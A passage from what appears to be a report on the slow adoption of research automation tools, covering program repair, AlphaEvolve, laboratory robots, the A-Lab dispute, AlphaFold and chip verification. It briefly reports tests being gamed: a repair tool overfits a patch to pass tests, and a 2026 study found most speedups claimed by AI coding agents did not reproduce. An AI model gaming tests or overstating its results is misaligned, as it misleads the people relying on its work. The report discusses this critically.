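The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of timing. The first group of warnings was tiny and concerned code already in use, whereas the warnings during review concerned bugs that the developer was about to introduce. Leaving old code alone can be sensible, since any change may break something. Many Coverity customers with more than about a thousand reported bugs, for example, recorded the old ones and fixed only new ones. But the high fix rate during review was not a fluke of a small sample, since by 2019 developers had fixed more than 100,000 issues reported by Infer before the code reached users.

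Facebook's engineers also wanted checks for concurrency errors, which Coverity had dropped. In 2016, the Infer team was working on a tool to prove that programs contain no data races, a type of concurrency error, and planned to launch it a year later. Engineers who were about to make part of the Android app run in several threads at once heard about the project and asked for help sooner. The team gave up on proving that no races existed and built a faster tool that reported likely ones. Concurrency errors are presumably much easier to explain to users who are already worried about them.

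### Repairing bugs automatically

A repair tool goes further than a warning and proposes a change to the code. Many research tools use the program's tests as a measured goal, and Noller and Gao give a small example of how this can go wrong. A function copies the first n characters of one text into another, using this loop:

```
while (++index < n)
    dest[index] = src[index];
```

It runs past the end if either text has room for fewer than n characters. Suppose there are three tests. Two ask for three characters and already pass, and one asks for four when there is room for only three. A repair tool can pass them all by changing the first line:

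```
while (++index < n && index < 3)
```

The patched function never copies more than three characters, even when it should copy ten, and it still runs past the end of a two-character text. The patch fits the tests instead of the program's purpose, which researchers call overfitting. A condition that keeps the index inside both texts would prevent this crash for every input, but it wouldn't guarantee that the function is otherwise correct.

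*Getafix* (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes a Facebook repair tool of the same name that learns from developers' past fixes. The tool groups these fixes into patterns, ranks the patterns that match a new warning and applies the best one. It then reruns Infer, which raised the warning, to check that the warning is gone, and shows the developer a single suggestion in the code review tool, typically within ten seconds.

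In Getafix's first three months, developers dealt with about 250 warnings of one type for which it had suggested a fix. They accepted 42% of the suggestions unchanged, and in another 9% of cases they wrote a different fix with the same effect. For two other types of warning, they accepted about 60% of the suggestions, but showing a suggestion raised the rate at which they fixed these types by only 4% and 12%, or about 80 extra fixes a month in total. Most of the accepted suggestions must have replaced fixes that developers would have written anyway. That still saves time, and developers fixed one of the two types about twice as fast, but the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of the benefit.

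Bader and colleagues kept a human reviewer because a patch can remove a warning and still do harm. For example, a common fix for a missing value is to return from the function early, which may skip code that should run. Ruling this out automatically would require a complete specification of the code's intended behavior, which Facebook didn't have.

SapFix, another Facebook tool, proposes fixes for crashes found by Sapienz, the company's automatic testing system. *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* announced that reviewers had accepted some of SapFix's patches and that these were running in production, which Facebook believed was a first for a codebase of that size. But SapFix was still in development, with an engineer confirming every fix, and Facebook was not using it on the same scale as Sapienz. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence of adoption,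 though it is good evidence of capability.

Noller and Gao surveyed 103 software practitioners in 2021 and found that 72% were willing to review machine-written patches, while only 7% were reluctant to use repair tools at all. Most would look at no more than five patches before losing trust or interest, and 63% would wait no longer than an hour. Noller and Gao then gave five well-known research tools an hour each per bug and looked at their ten highest-ranked patches. The tools could not produce good patches within these limits, so developers were probably right to ignore them.

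Other studies have found a preference for human-written patches. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes an experiment in which 72 students and 96 developers judged patches from two repair tools. They accepted more patches from PAR, which follows patterns in human fixes, than from GenProg, which evolves patches through repeated variation and selection. This may reflect trust in familiar-looking code, but PAR's patches may also have been better. Earlier research cited in the same paper found machine-written patches slightly harder to maintain, which is some reason for caution about them.

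How patches reach programmers seems to matter here too. In *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*, Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues (2023) mention a tool at the financial data company that removed obsolete switches from code and opened a separate pull request for each change. Engineers accepted 5–8% of these changes in their daily work. Williams and colleagues then built B-Assist, which puts suggestions into pull requests that engineers already have open, and the 11 engineers in their final study accepted about 75%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tools proposed different kinds of changes and the 11 engineers had agreed to sit down and look at suggestions. Williams and colleagues criticise earlier controlled studies on similar grounds, since the acceptance rates of 42–50% in those studies came from engineers who were already inclined to accept.

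The 5–8% figure is probably more useful for predicting what happens when a company simply switches a tool on. Companies have little reason to publish such figures. Bloomberg gave its figure to explain why it built a better tool, and Facebook reported its near-zero fix rate alongside a later rate of 70%. A company whose tool failed and stayed unused would have no later success to report, so the published record almost certainly makes deployment look easier than it is.

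Repair tools based on language models have made many more patches possible, but people still have to review them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that tries to fix a broken test as soon as the company's systems detect it. In three months it published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and accepted 405, about a quarter of those published. In *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), three experienced developers judged 195 fixes from a newer system at Google and found 131 correct. That share is much higher, but the panel judged only whether the fixes were correct, and nobody had to put them into their own code.

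### When the result can be measured

AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, avoided many of these problems because their users could measure the results and put them into software that was already running. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes AlphaEvolve as a continuation of AlphaDev, which found better sorting algorithms. AlphaDev searched for shorter sequences of processor instructions that sort a handful of numbers. A tester can run a three-number routine on all 13 possible orders, including ties, and then time it. The LLVM project, which maintains widely used programming tools, replaced older routines in its C++ library with AlphaDev's. Programmers who call the library's sorting function get the faster code without learning anything new.

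AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to a much wider range of code. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a script that tests and scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the system builds on those that score best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google already had a scheduler to put the rule into, so one team's decision was enough to benefit everyone who used the data centres.

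A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described routine use of the system itself. Google was regularly using it to help design its next generation of AI chips, and had built one of the system's circuit designs into the silicon. Google also used it to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, in two days instead of the months this had previously taken. These uses meet the definition of adoption, at least within the company that built the tool.

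The latest reports concern outside customers. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to everyone on its cloud service. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from organisations that had tried it. The payments company Klarna searched through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%. But several of the other statements describe trials. The chip maker Infineon refers to "initial experiments", and the software company Kinaxis reports gains in "early testing" on benchmark data. Google chose these customers to advertise a product, and there is no count of those who tried it and gave up.

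People still have to specify the goal. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts, and its evaluator had to combine accuracy over 7 and 28 days with a heavy penalty for predicting too little demand. Someone who knew the business had to decide that running out of stock was worse than having too much. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results. Writing an evaluator is usually easier than writing a full logical specification, but it can still be most of the work when the problem is unfamiliar.

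A score can also leave out something important, as the three tests did in the copying example. *CVEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for finding ways to process scientific data, warns that a search can fit the scoring data too closely unless its developers set aside other data for a final test. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, AlphaEvolve produces candidate changes to speed up the company's software, but engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

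A measurable goal also helps only if someone measures the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes that AI coding agents proposed to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of them and mostly gave no reason for their decisions. When the researchers re-ran claimed improvements from the rejected changes, most of the gains did not appear.

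## Case studies and cost data: laboratory automation

AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs because running each one on a computer costs little. In a laboratory, a person or a robot has to move the liquids, every failed attempt uses up material, and yeast takes days to grow however fast the robot is. Machines that do much of the handling have been on sale for decades. Drug companies use them heavily, while most university laboratories still do the work by hand.

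### From a pipetting robot to a self-driving laboratory

Much of laboratory biology consists of a few repeated operations, such as measuring out liquid, mixing, spinning samples in a centrifuge and taking readings. A liquid handler automates the measuring. It is a set of pipettes on rails that fills the wells of a microplate, a plastic tray with, for example, 96 or 384 wells. Robot arms can then carry the plate to an incubator, a centrifuge or a reader, while scheduling software controls when each machine starts. A person still decides what to test with this equipment, whereas in a self-driving laboratory a program also interprets the results and chooses the next experiment.

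Individual laboratory machines already work well. *A review on the advances in non-application specific laboratory automation* (El Hariry, Polomoshnov and colleagues) identifies connecting them as the expensive part. Many manufacturers use closed control software, so outside programs can't start the machines and someone has to press the button by hand. Doors and loading trays are designed for human hands, so some laboratories have to build special grippers to open them. El Hariry and colleagues work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the drug company Roche, so even a large company with its own engineers runs into these problems.

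### The automation gap

Holland and Davies, an automation engineer and the head of a research laboratory, use the term "automation gap" for the difference in automation between academic laboratories and industrial or clinical ones. Single-purpose equipment, such as centrifuges and machines for copying DNA, costs £500 to £60,000 and dominates academic laboratories' equipment budgets. Most of it does things that nobody could do by hand, and machines that replace handwork are much rarer. Equipment that users can reconfigure for different tasks costs £70,000 to £120,000, and a fully automatic system costs £100,000 to £1 million. Complete systems for growing cells, a job that takes researchers many hours, had been on sale for more than 18 years by 2020 but were still rare in research.

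Holland and Davies blame the low use of automation in university laboratories on the way research is funded. A factory manager can justify a robot by the profit it will add, but the head of a laboratory can promise only more research, which is hard to measure. Grants usually last five years at most. Applicants often have to list large equipment before they know which protocols the project will need, and funders want answers to new scientific questions rather than better engineering. The people who know which steps are worth automating are mostly doctoral students and researchers on short contracts, who will leave before a robot pays off. Holland and Davies also describe a "benevolent culture" of spending on people over equipment. This is reasonable for a university, since a student who spends a year pipetting is also training to be a scientist.

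Research protocols also keep changing, whereas a clinical laboratory runs the same tests every day. Researchers may stop improving a protocol once a machine runs it, because they assume the protocol is already as good as it can be or don't feel allowed to alter an expensive machine that others share.

This account comes from two practitioners and a reading of the literature, so it is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how much each one matters. Wright describes a similar mismatch in *Lab Automation in R&D*. Wright says many research laboratories abandon their automated systems and go back to manual work because the systems were designed for large-scale screening in manufacturing or clinical settings. Wright's company sells more flexible machines, so Wright has a reason to stress this explanation, but equipment makers don't often volunteer that customers give up on automation.

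### When a robot pays for itself

Wright gives figures for one task. Avrok BioSciences needed two technicians for 45 minutes to bring all the DNA or RNA samples on a plate to the same concentration. With a liquid handler, a plate took 20 to 25 minutes. If one person stays with the machine throughout, that saves about 1.1 hours of staff time per plate. The number of plates needed to recover the investment is

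(price of the robot + cost of programming it) / value of staff time saved per plate

The bottom of Holland and Davies's price range for reconfigurable machines is £70,000. If programming and testing take 80 hours and staff cost £30 an hour, the total investment is £72,400. Each plate then saves about £34, so the robot pays for itself after roughly 2,150 plates. For a laboratory that works 48 weeks a year, that would take nine years at five plates a week, five years (the whole length of a long grant) at nine, and less than one year at 50. Cheaper labour makes the robot harder to justify, because if a student does the work at half the hourly cost, the number of plates needed to recover the investment nearly doubles.

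Programming is a small part of this investment, but every new protocol requires more of it. At 1.1 hours saved per plate, it takes about 70 plates to recover 80 hours of programming, even if the robot itself was free. A researcher who changes the method every few weeks may never run that many plates with one protocol. Avrok's choice fits this, since many of the machines it tried needed skilled programmers and it settled on one that reads a simple spreadsheet file.

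The calculation leaves out maintenance, consumables and bench space, so it understates the cost of the robot. It also leaves out any gain in quality, which would favour the robot, though at Avrok the robot was about as consistent as a careful person.

### Why drug companies automated screening

In high-throughput screening, a drug company tests a large collection of compounds against one biological target to find the few that affect it. The collection may contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of compounds, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). At one compound per well, 500,000 compounds fill about 1,300 plates of 384 wells, so 80 hours of programming comes to less than four minutes per plate. Eve, a screening robot that Sparkes and colleagues were developing, could test more than 10,000 compounds a day,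 or all 500,000 in about 50 days.

Several other conditions were favourable. Manufacturers had largely settled on the same outer dimensions for plates, so machines from different companies could handle them. The work mostly involves liquids, and in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), Ross King, who led the development of Eve, says these are much easier to move around than solids. False alarms are easy to find because the same robot can test the promising compounds again. The plan for Eve was to retest each one several times at different concentrations before going further. A useful compound that the first test misses is usually not found later. A drug company that finds a good compound also keeps the profit, and Holland and Davies point out that it can plan its automation around a 20-year patent.

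The publicly funded Human Genome Project benefited from automation for some of the same reasons. It lasted far longer than an ordinary grant and repeated one procedure an enormous number of times. This suggests universities could have automated more work of this kind if they had had more of it to do.

### Unconnected instruments

Companies have not solved the problem of integration, though. Buntz (2025), in *Why R&D automation doesn’t always translate into smoother workflows*, collects several surveys, mostly of people in the drug and biotechnology industries:

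| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDBS | 856 biopharma professionals in the US, UK and Europe | 30% named poor integration, and 31% lack of flexibility, as a top problem with their data systems |
| Pistoia Alliance | just over 200 experts worldwide | 57% named data silos, the most common complaint |
| MachineQ | 400 US laboratory professionals at life-science companies with over $1 billion in revenue | 56% of laboratories tracked equipment use by hand, and 14% had no system |

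In a Benchling report, about 90% of respondents said they had a platform for research data, but only 37% of those at small companies said more than 60% of their instruments were connected. Scientists spend 15–25% of their time, or six to ten hours of a 40-hour week, moving data between systems by hand, according to an analysis sponsored by Sapio Sciences.

IDBS, Benchling and Sapio sell laboratory software, and MachineQ sells equipment tracking, so each has a product for the problem it asked about. Sapio's figure does not come from a survey of its own that anyone could check. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the general complaint matches what El Hariry and colleagues found by examining the equipment itself.

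### Adam, a robot that chose its own experiments

Adam, which King and colleagues built before Eve, went into operation at Aberystwyth University in Wales at the end of 2005 and studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast has certain enzymes but not which genes produce them. For each enzyme, Adam looked up the genes that produce it in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and treated the best matches as candidates.

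To test a candidate gene, Adam used a yeast strain that lacked it. Adam grew the strain with and without nutrients that should affect its growth if the guess was right, and compared the results with the growth of normal yeast. Three robot arms moved the plates between a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers and readers, while people supplied the yeast strains and consumables. Adam could set up to 1,000 experiments running a day, and a typical one lasted four days.

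Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. Sparkes and colleagues report that people verified three of these conclusions with manual experiments and found evidence for another six in the literature. The report also describes how Adam mistakenly concluded that one gene produces the enzyme glutaminase. Its measurements fit that conclusion, but the gene is part of a system that regulates the cell's metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation, and more experiments of the same type would not have exposed the error.

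Adam cost $1 million to build, excluding running costs, according to Scientific American's *Meet Adam and Eve*. In the Robohub interview, King recalls that "for many years, not much happened" afterwards. The financial crisis had made British research funders more cautious, and few other scientists were interested until AI in general became prominent, especially after 2017. They had heard of Adam, since *The Automation of Science*, which announced its results, has 493 citations.

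Funding is plausibly part of the explanation, but Adam's builders gave a simpler one in 2010, when they wrote that they did not yet consider such systems "cost-effective" compared with human scientists. Adam had shown that a machine could complete the whole cycle of research in one narrow area, but building another wasn't yet worth the money. It would therefore be misleading to count the adoption lag of robot scientists from 2009.

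### Renting a laboratory

If a robot must process thousands of plates to pay for itself, small laboratories could share one by sending their experiments over the internet to a cloud laboratory. Transcriptic opened such a service in 2014. According to Campus Technology's *Transcriptic Launches Science-as-a-Service Platform* (2014), researchers could keep control of their experiments by writing their own machine-readable protocols.

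Price was not obviously the obstacle to using cloud laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that they charged about half as much as conventional contract research companies, and that an average experiment at Emerald Cloud Lab, a competitor of Transcriptic, cost $25. The Guardian quoted Emerald's co-founder Frezza as saying that its most experienced users did the work of ten scientists. Yet most of Transcriptic's customers in 2019 were large drug companies, which could have afforded their own robots.

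Transcriptic merged with 3Scan to form Strateos. Strateos' *News and Media* page lists a robotic laboratory with the drug company Eli Lilly in January 2020 and $56 million of new investment in June 2021. By 2023, Strateos had more than 200 instruments at its sites in California. That April, it shifted from selling remote access to its own laboratories to building private ones on customers' premises, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). Strateos presented the change as a response to demand, and also mentioned a staff reorganisation. The company that had opened the field was now seeking customers with enough work to fill a laboratory of their own.

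The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* suggests why individual researchers held back. They could not improvise during an experiment or notice something unexpected at the bench. Some wondered whether they could trust data from a distant warehouse, and many groups would struggle to pay for both their own staff and a cloud laboratory. The guide quotes Strateos's prices for screening projects, which range from over $100,000 for a small collection of molecules to over $500,000 for one with more than 500,000. Even when the price is only about a dollar per molecule, the total can be more than a small group can spend.

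Customers who rent also have to turn familiar procedures into exact instructions, and a protocol that will run only ten times may not be worth that effort, whatever the rental price. The guide suggests that universities could make a single agreement for all their researchers instead of leaving each group to pay from its grants. Carnegie Mellon University set out to build its own cloud laboratory on Emerald's platform, which would give its researchers access, though they would still have to write their own protocols.

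### The A-Lab and its new materials

In November 2023, a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team's laboratory, the A-Lab, works. The targets come from databases of compounds that physics calculations predict to be stable. Language models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and a temperature. One robot weighs and mixes the powders, a second puts them in a furnace, and a third takes the product, which the system grinds and examines with X-rays.

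X-rays scattered off a crystal produce peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's machine-learning models compare this pattern of peaks with those of known and predicted compounds, and an automatic fitting program estimates how much of each compound is present. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another algorithm proposes a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets.

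In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. The automatic fits to the X-ray patterns were often poor, and in many cases known compounds explained the patterns better. A deeper problem was disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Sodium and potassium atoms do this, for example, when sodium chloride and potassium chloride form a mixed crystal. A crystal with the same ingredients could in principle be ordered, with each element in its own fixed positions, and that would be a different material. The prediction databases contain only ordered crystals, because the calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a given point. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known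 disordered compounds. X-ray patterns do not always reveal the difference, particularly if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to earlier criticism by arguing that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). This is a fair defence of the experiment but a weaker one of the word "new", which readers had taken to mean new to science.

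In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, then analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, which makes the corrected result 36 of 57 targets. This count includes partly disordered versions of a target, which Leeman and colleagues would not accept as the predicted material. The A-Lab can therefore claim to have made most of its targets by a loose definition, but the claim of scientific discovery does not hold. It took more than two years to establish what the robots had made in 17 days.

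Checking is hard even for people who know about these problems. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds from the databases. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met this standard, and ten formed disordered versions instead. Another three turned out to have been described in earlier papers, which the team discovered only in a later, more thorough literature search. One database marked one of these three as "theoretical", although a standard catalogue of known crystals listed it. X-ray measurements could not have shown whether a compound was new. The compounds were of different types from the A-Lab's, so the two success rates are not comparable.

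### AI in charge of the experiments

Some self-driving laboratories avoid this trouble because their instruments measure the goal directly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review from November 2026, describes one called Rainbow, which made 3,648 batches of nanocrystals in search of ones that emit light efficiently and in a narrow range of colours. A measurement shows whether a batch does. King observes that most automated systems optimise something in this way rather than test a hypothesis the way Adam did.

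General-purpose language models can now also write the instructions for laboratory robots. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon had GPT-4 plan reactions and run them on a liquid handler, although a person still carried the plates between machines. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched a cloud laboratory with more than 70 instruments that researchers can use through an AI-driven system. AI companies have also begun to build their own laboratories. In 2025, Periodic Labs, co-founded by A-Lab paper co-author Ekin Dogus Cubuk, announced $300 million in funding for AI systems with robotic laboratories to test their ideas. King thinks many people in AI still underestimate how much they need experiments because they have done so well with simulation.

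AI-written protocols mainly reduce the cost of programming. In the earlier example, free programming would hardly affect the decision to buy a robot, since the break-even point would fall only from about 2,150 plates to 2,070. It would matter much more to a laboratory that already owns a robot or rents time on one. A protocol that previously had to run on 70 plates to recover the cost of programming it might be worth automating for two or three, if the AI-written instructions work without much testing. That would remove one of the main reasons why frequent protocol changes kept robots out of university research, and it could make cloud laboratories attractive to the small customers they failed to win in the 2010s.

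The robot, its consumables and the bench space cost the same whether a person or an AI system writes the protocol. An AI system may be able to write the missing software for a machine whose controls are accessible, but it can't open a door designed to be opened by hand. Experiments would also still take as long as the chemistry or biology requires, which for Adam's yeast was four days.

AI may also make some of the checking easier. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied a model that estimates how likely a compound is to be disordered from its chemical formula alone. It gave a probability above 50% to nine of the ten compounds that turned out to be disordered, and 20% or less to the three new ones. A laboratory could use such a model to drop doubtful targets before trying to make them. But nine other targets also scored 20% or less and produced mixtures of other substances, which the team found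 out only by attempting the syntheses and analysing the results.

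## Comparison cases: research tools that were taken up quickly

Most of the tools described so far went unused for years. Their histories show which frictions people ran into, but not which ones caused the neglect. If eight of ten neglected tools were hard to fit into existing work, but so were eight of ten successful ones, that difficulty would not explain the neglect. Researchers who study only failures run into this selection problem because they cannot distinguish a cause of failure from a trait common to successful tools too.

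Adding successful cases helps, but three well-known successes are not a random sample either, and they differ from the failures in many ways. Comparisons are more convincing when most things stay the same, as when Facebook delivered the same Infer warnings at two different moments. AlphaFold, formal verification of chips and automatic differentiation each allow at least one such comparison.

### AlphaFold

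A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), finding one shape by experiment takes months to years and often costs $100,000 or more. Biologists have found the shapes of about 130,000 proteins this way since the 1970s, but they know the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions.

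Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a competition held every two years, programs predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. Up to 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

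In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million. Biologists could look up a prediction without installing anything, and most pages of UniProt, the main protein database, soon displayed one. *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022) reported that more than 500,000 researchers had used the database in its first year. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reported 1.6 million visitors by January 2024, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 4.5 million users by late 2025.

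The records that crystallographers file with their results are better evidence of routine use than website visits. When X-rays scatter off a protein crystal, the detector records the strength of the waves but not their phases (how their peaks line up), and crystallographers need both to work out the structure. They usually borrow approximate phases from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no relative of known structure than for proteins with one. By early 2024 that gap had fallen below ten points, because crystallographers could use a predicted structure instead.

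Hill and Stein looked at structures solved this way whose depositors had named their starting model. By early 2024, more than half of the structures without a known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one. Crystallographers who already had a good starting model mostly, and sensibly, kept using it. Specialists in predicting how proteins bind to each other adopted AI methods even faster. Lensink, Raouraoua and colleagues (2025), in *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era*, found that most groups in a long-running prediction contest used them from the first round after AlphaFold's release.

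Crystallographers could also use AlphaFold's predictions in software they already had. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, both major crystallography packages added functions that import a prediction and remove its unreliable parts.

Those functions rely on a score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold attaches to every amino acid to show how reliable its position is. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared the scores with the actual errors, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

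| Confidence score | Median error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Two crystals of the same protein typically differ by 0.3 Å. The confidence scores help separate accurate regions from inaccurate ones, but even in the top-scoring group, one position in ten is substantially wrong. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins score above 90. With scores like these, a researcher applying the delegation rule can estimate the success rate p for each part of the output, instead of guessing a single value for the whole, and concentrate on checking the doubtful parts.

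Crystallographers can also check a prediction with little extra work, because it has to fit X-ray data that they collect anyway. Terwilliger's team took 215 structures that other researchers had solved by more laborious methods and found that an AlphaFold prediction worked as the starting model for 208 of them. A chemist who uses a prediction to design a drug has no X-ray data to check it against. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out drug molecules and anything else bound to the protein, even though these can change the protein's shape. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

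Experimental work on protein structures did not decline after AlphaFold's release, although the tool could have threatened the biologists best placed to use it. Hill and Stein found that biologists deposited new structures at about the same rate as before, and that more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the study period used data collected after the release. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate, which suggests that the structures were still useful and that biologists were not continuing the work only because they preferred what they had trained for.

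Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold led biologists to explore new proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that it raised structure deposits by 41% for proteins that it predicts with high confidence throughout. This estimate compares proteins with one another, so it doesn't mean that total deposits worldwide rose by 41%. The increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure, and the number of first structures did not increase. Google DeepMind (2025) instead cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel structures. DeepMind supported that analysis, although the lab's *AI in Science* states that the lab kept full control of it. Comparing users with other researchers can also mislead, because research cited by Hill and Stein found that highly productive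 structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein found that research outside structural biology on proteins without an earlier structure grew by 16–25% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no clear change in early drug research, where a structure is of limited use until someone has shown that the protein matters in a disease. Rapid adoption therefore did not bring equally rapid benefits at every later stage.

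### Chip design after the Pentium bug

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got certain rare divisions wrong. The chip looked up part of each calculation in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake that left 16 entries out of the table, including five whose absence could cause wrong answers. Intel at first called the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

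Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. Formal verification proves that a circuit behaves correctly for every input. *JasperGold* (McLellan, 2019) describes it as mostly an academic subject in the early 1990s, able to handle only toy problems. It quotes the Intel engineer Bob Bentley, who described management's reaction to the bug as "Don't ever let this happen again". By 1996 Intel was proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit.

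The Pentium bug raised the value of catching errors. If a verification effort costs $5 million, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of a $475 million bug by just over one percentage point. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of Intel slides, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would by then cost $12 billion, and at that price a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points is enough. But the tools must also have improved a good deal between the toy problems and the Pentium proofs, so the bug doesn't fully explain their adoption.

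Elsewhere in the industry, adoption speed depended on the type of verification. Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of the same circuit, such as the versions before and after an optimisation, and proves that they behave identically. Nobody has to write a specification, because the earlier version serves as one. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* dates the first commercial tools to the mid-1990s, and equivalence checking has since become a standard step in chip design.

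Property checking has spread much more slowly. It requires engineers to write down what the circuit should do, such as answer every request within four clock cycles. Surveys published by Siemens, which sells verification software, showed use of property checking rising by 53% between 2007 and 2010, but Siemens later put growth since 2012 at only 4.2% a year. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of chip designs use it.

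Vendors then packaged common checks as ready-made applications that generate the properties automatically and need no specialist skills. According to Siemens, adoption of these applications rose by 62% between 2012 and 2014, while property checking grew only incrementally. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* notes that they now make up about half of the reported use of formal verification. Engineers chose them for convenience, even though property checking is more powerful and covers more kinds of error.

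Even at Intel, the memory of the 1994 Pentium bug was not enough to get every division to use formal verification widely. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022) asked why adoption was still low and described a campaign to raise it in Intel's graphics division. Engineers found the method intimidating, and managers could not easily see its progress or what they got for their money. KiranKumar and colleagues provided training, libraries of standard properties and a graphical interface that handled the setup.

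Chip designers now use AI in verification too, but usually for only part of the work. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* summarises a 2026 survey of 604 people, in which 82.8% reported using AI beyond pilot projects but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. Chip designers have reason to want better tools. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents said that the first manufactured version of their chip worked, down from 14.4% in 2024.

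### Automatic differentiation

Training a neural network requires the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient from the code that computes the error. It breaks the calculation into simple steps whose derivatives are known and combines those derivatives with the chain rule.

Take a network with one weight w and one offset b. It receives the input 3 and should output 10, and its error is L = (3w + b − 10)². With w = 2 and b = 1, the program first works down the table to get the values. It then works back up from L to find how fast L changes with each intermediate result:

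| Step | Value | Rate of change of L |
|---|---|---|
| u = 3 × w | 6 | −6 |
| v = u + b | 7 | −6 |
| e = v − 10 | −3 | 2 × e = −6 |
| L = e² | 9 | 1 |

Since b feeds directly into v, its rate is also −6. A change in w has three times as much effect on u, so its rate is −18. Raising w by 0.01 should lower the error by about 0.18, and recomputing L gives 8.82 instead of 9. Both rates are negative, so training would increase w and b.

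This backward pass gives the rates for all weights at once. Changing one weight at a time and recomputing the error would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. Working out the formulas by hand avoids those runs, but a researcher can easily make a mistake and has to redo the work whenever the network's design changes.

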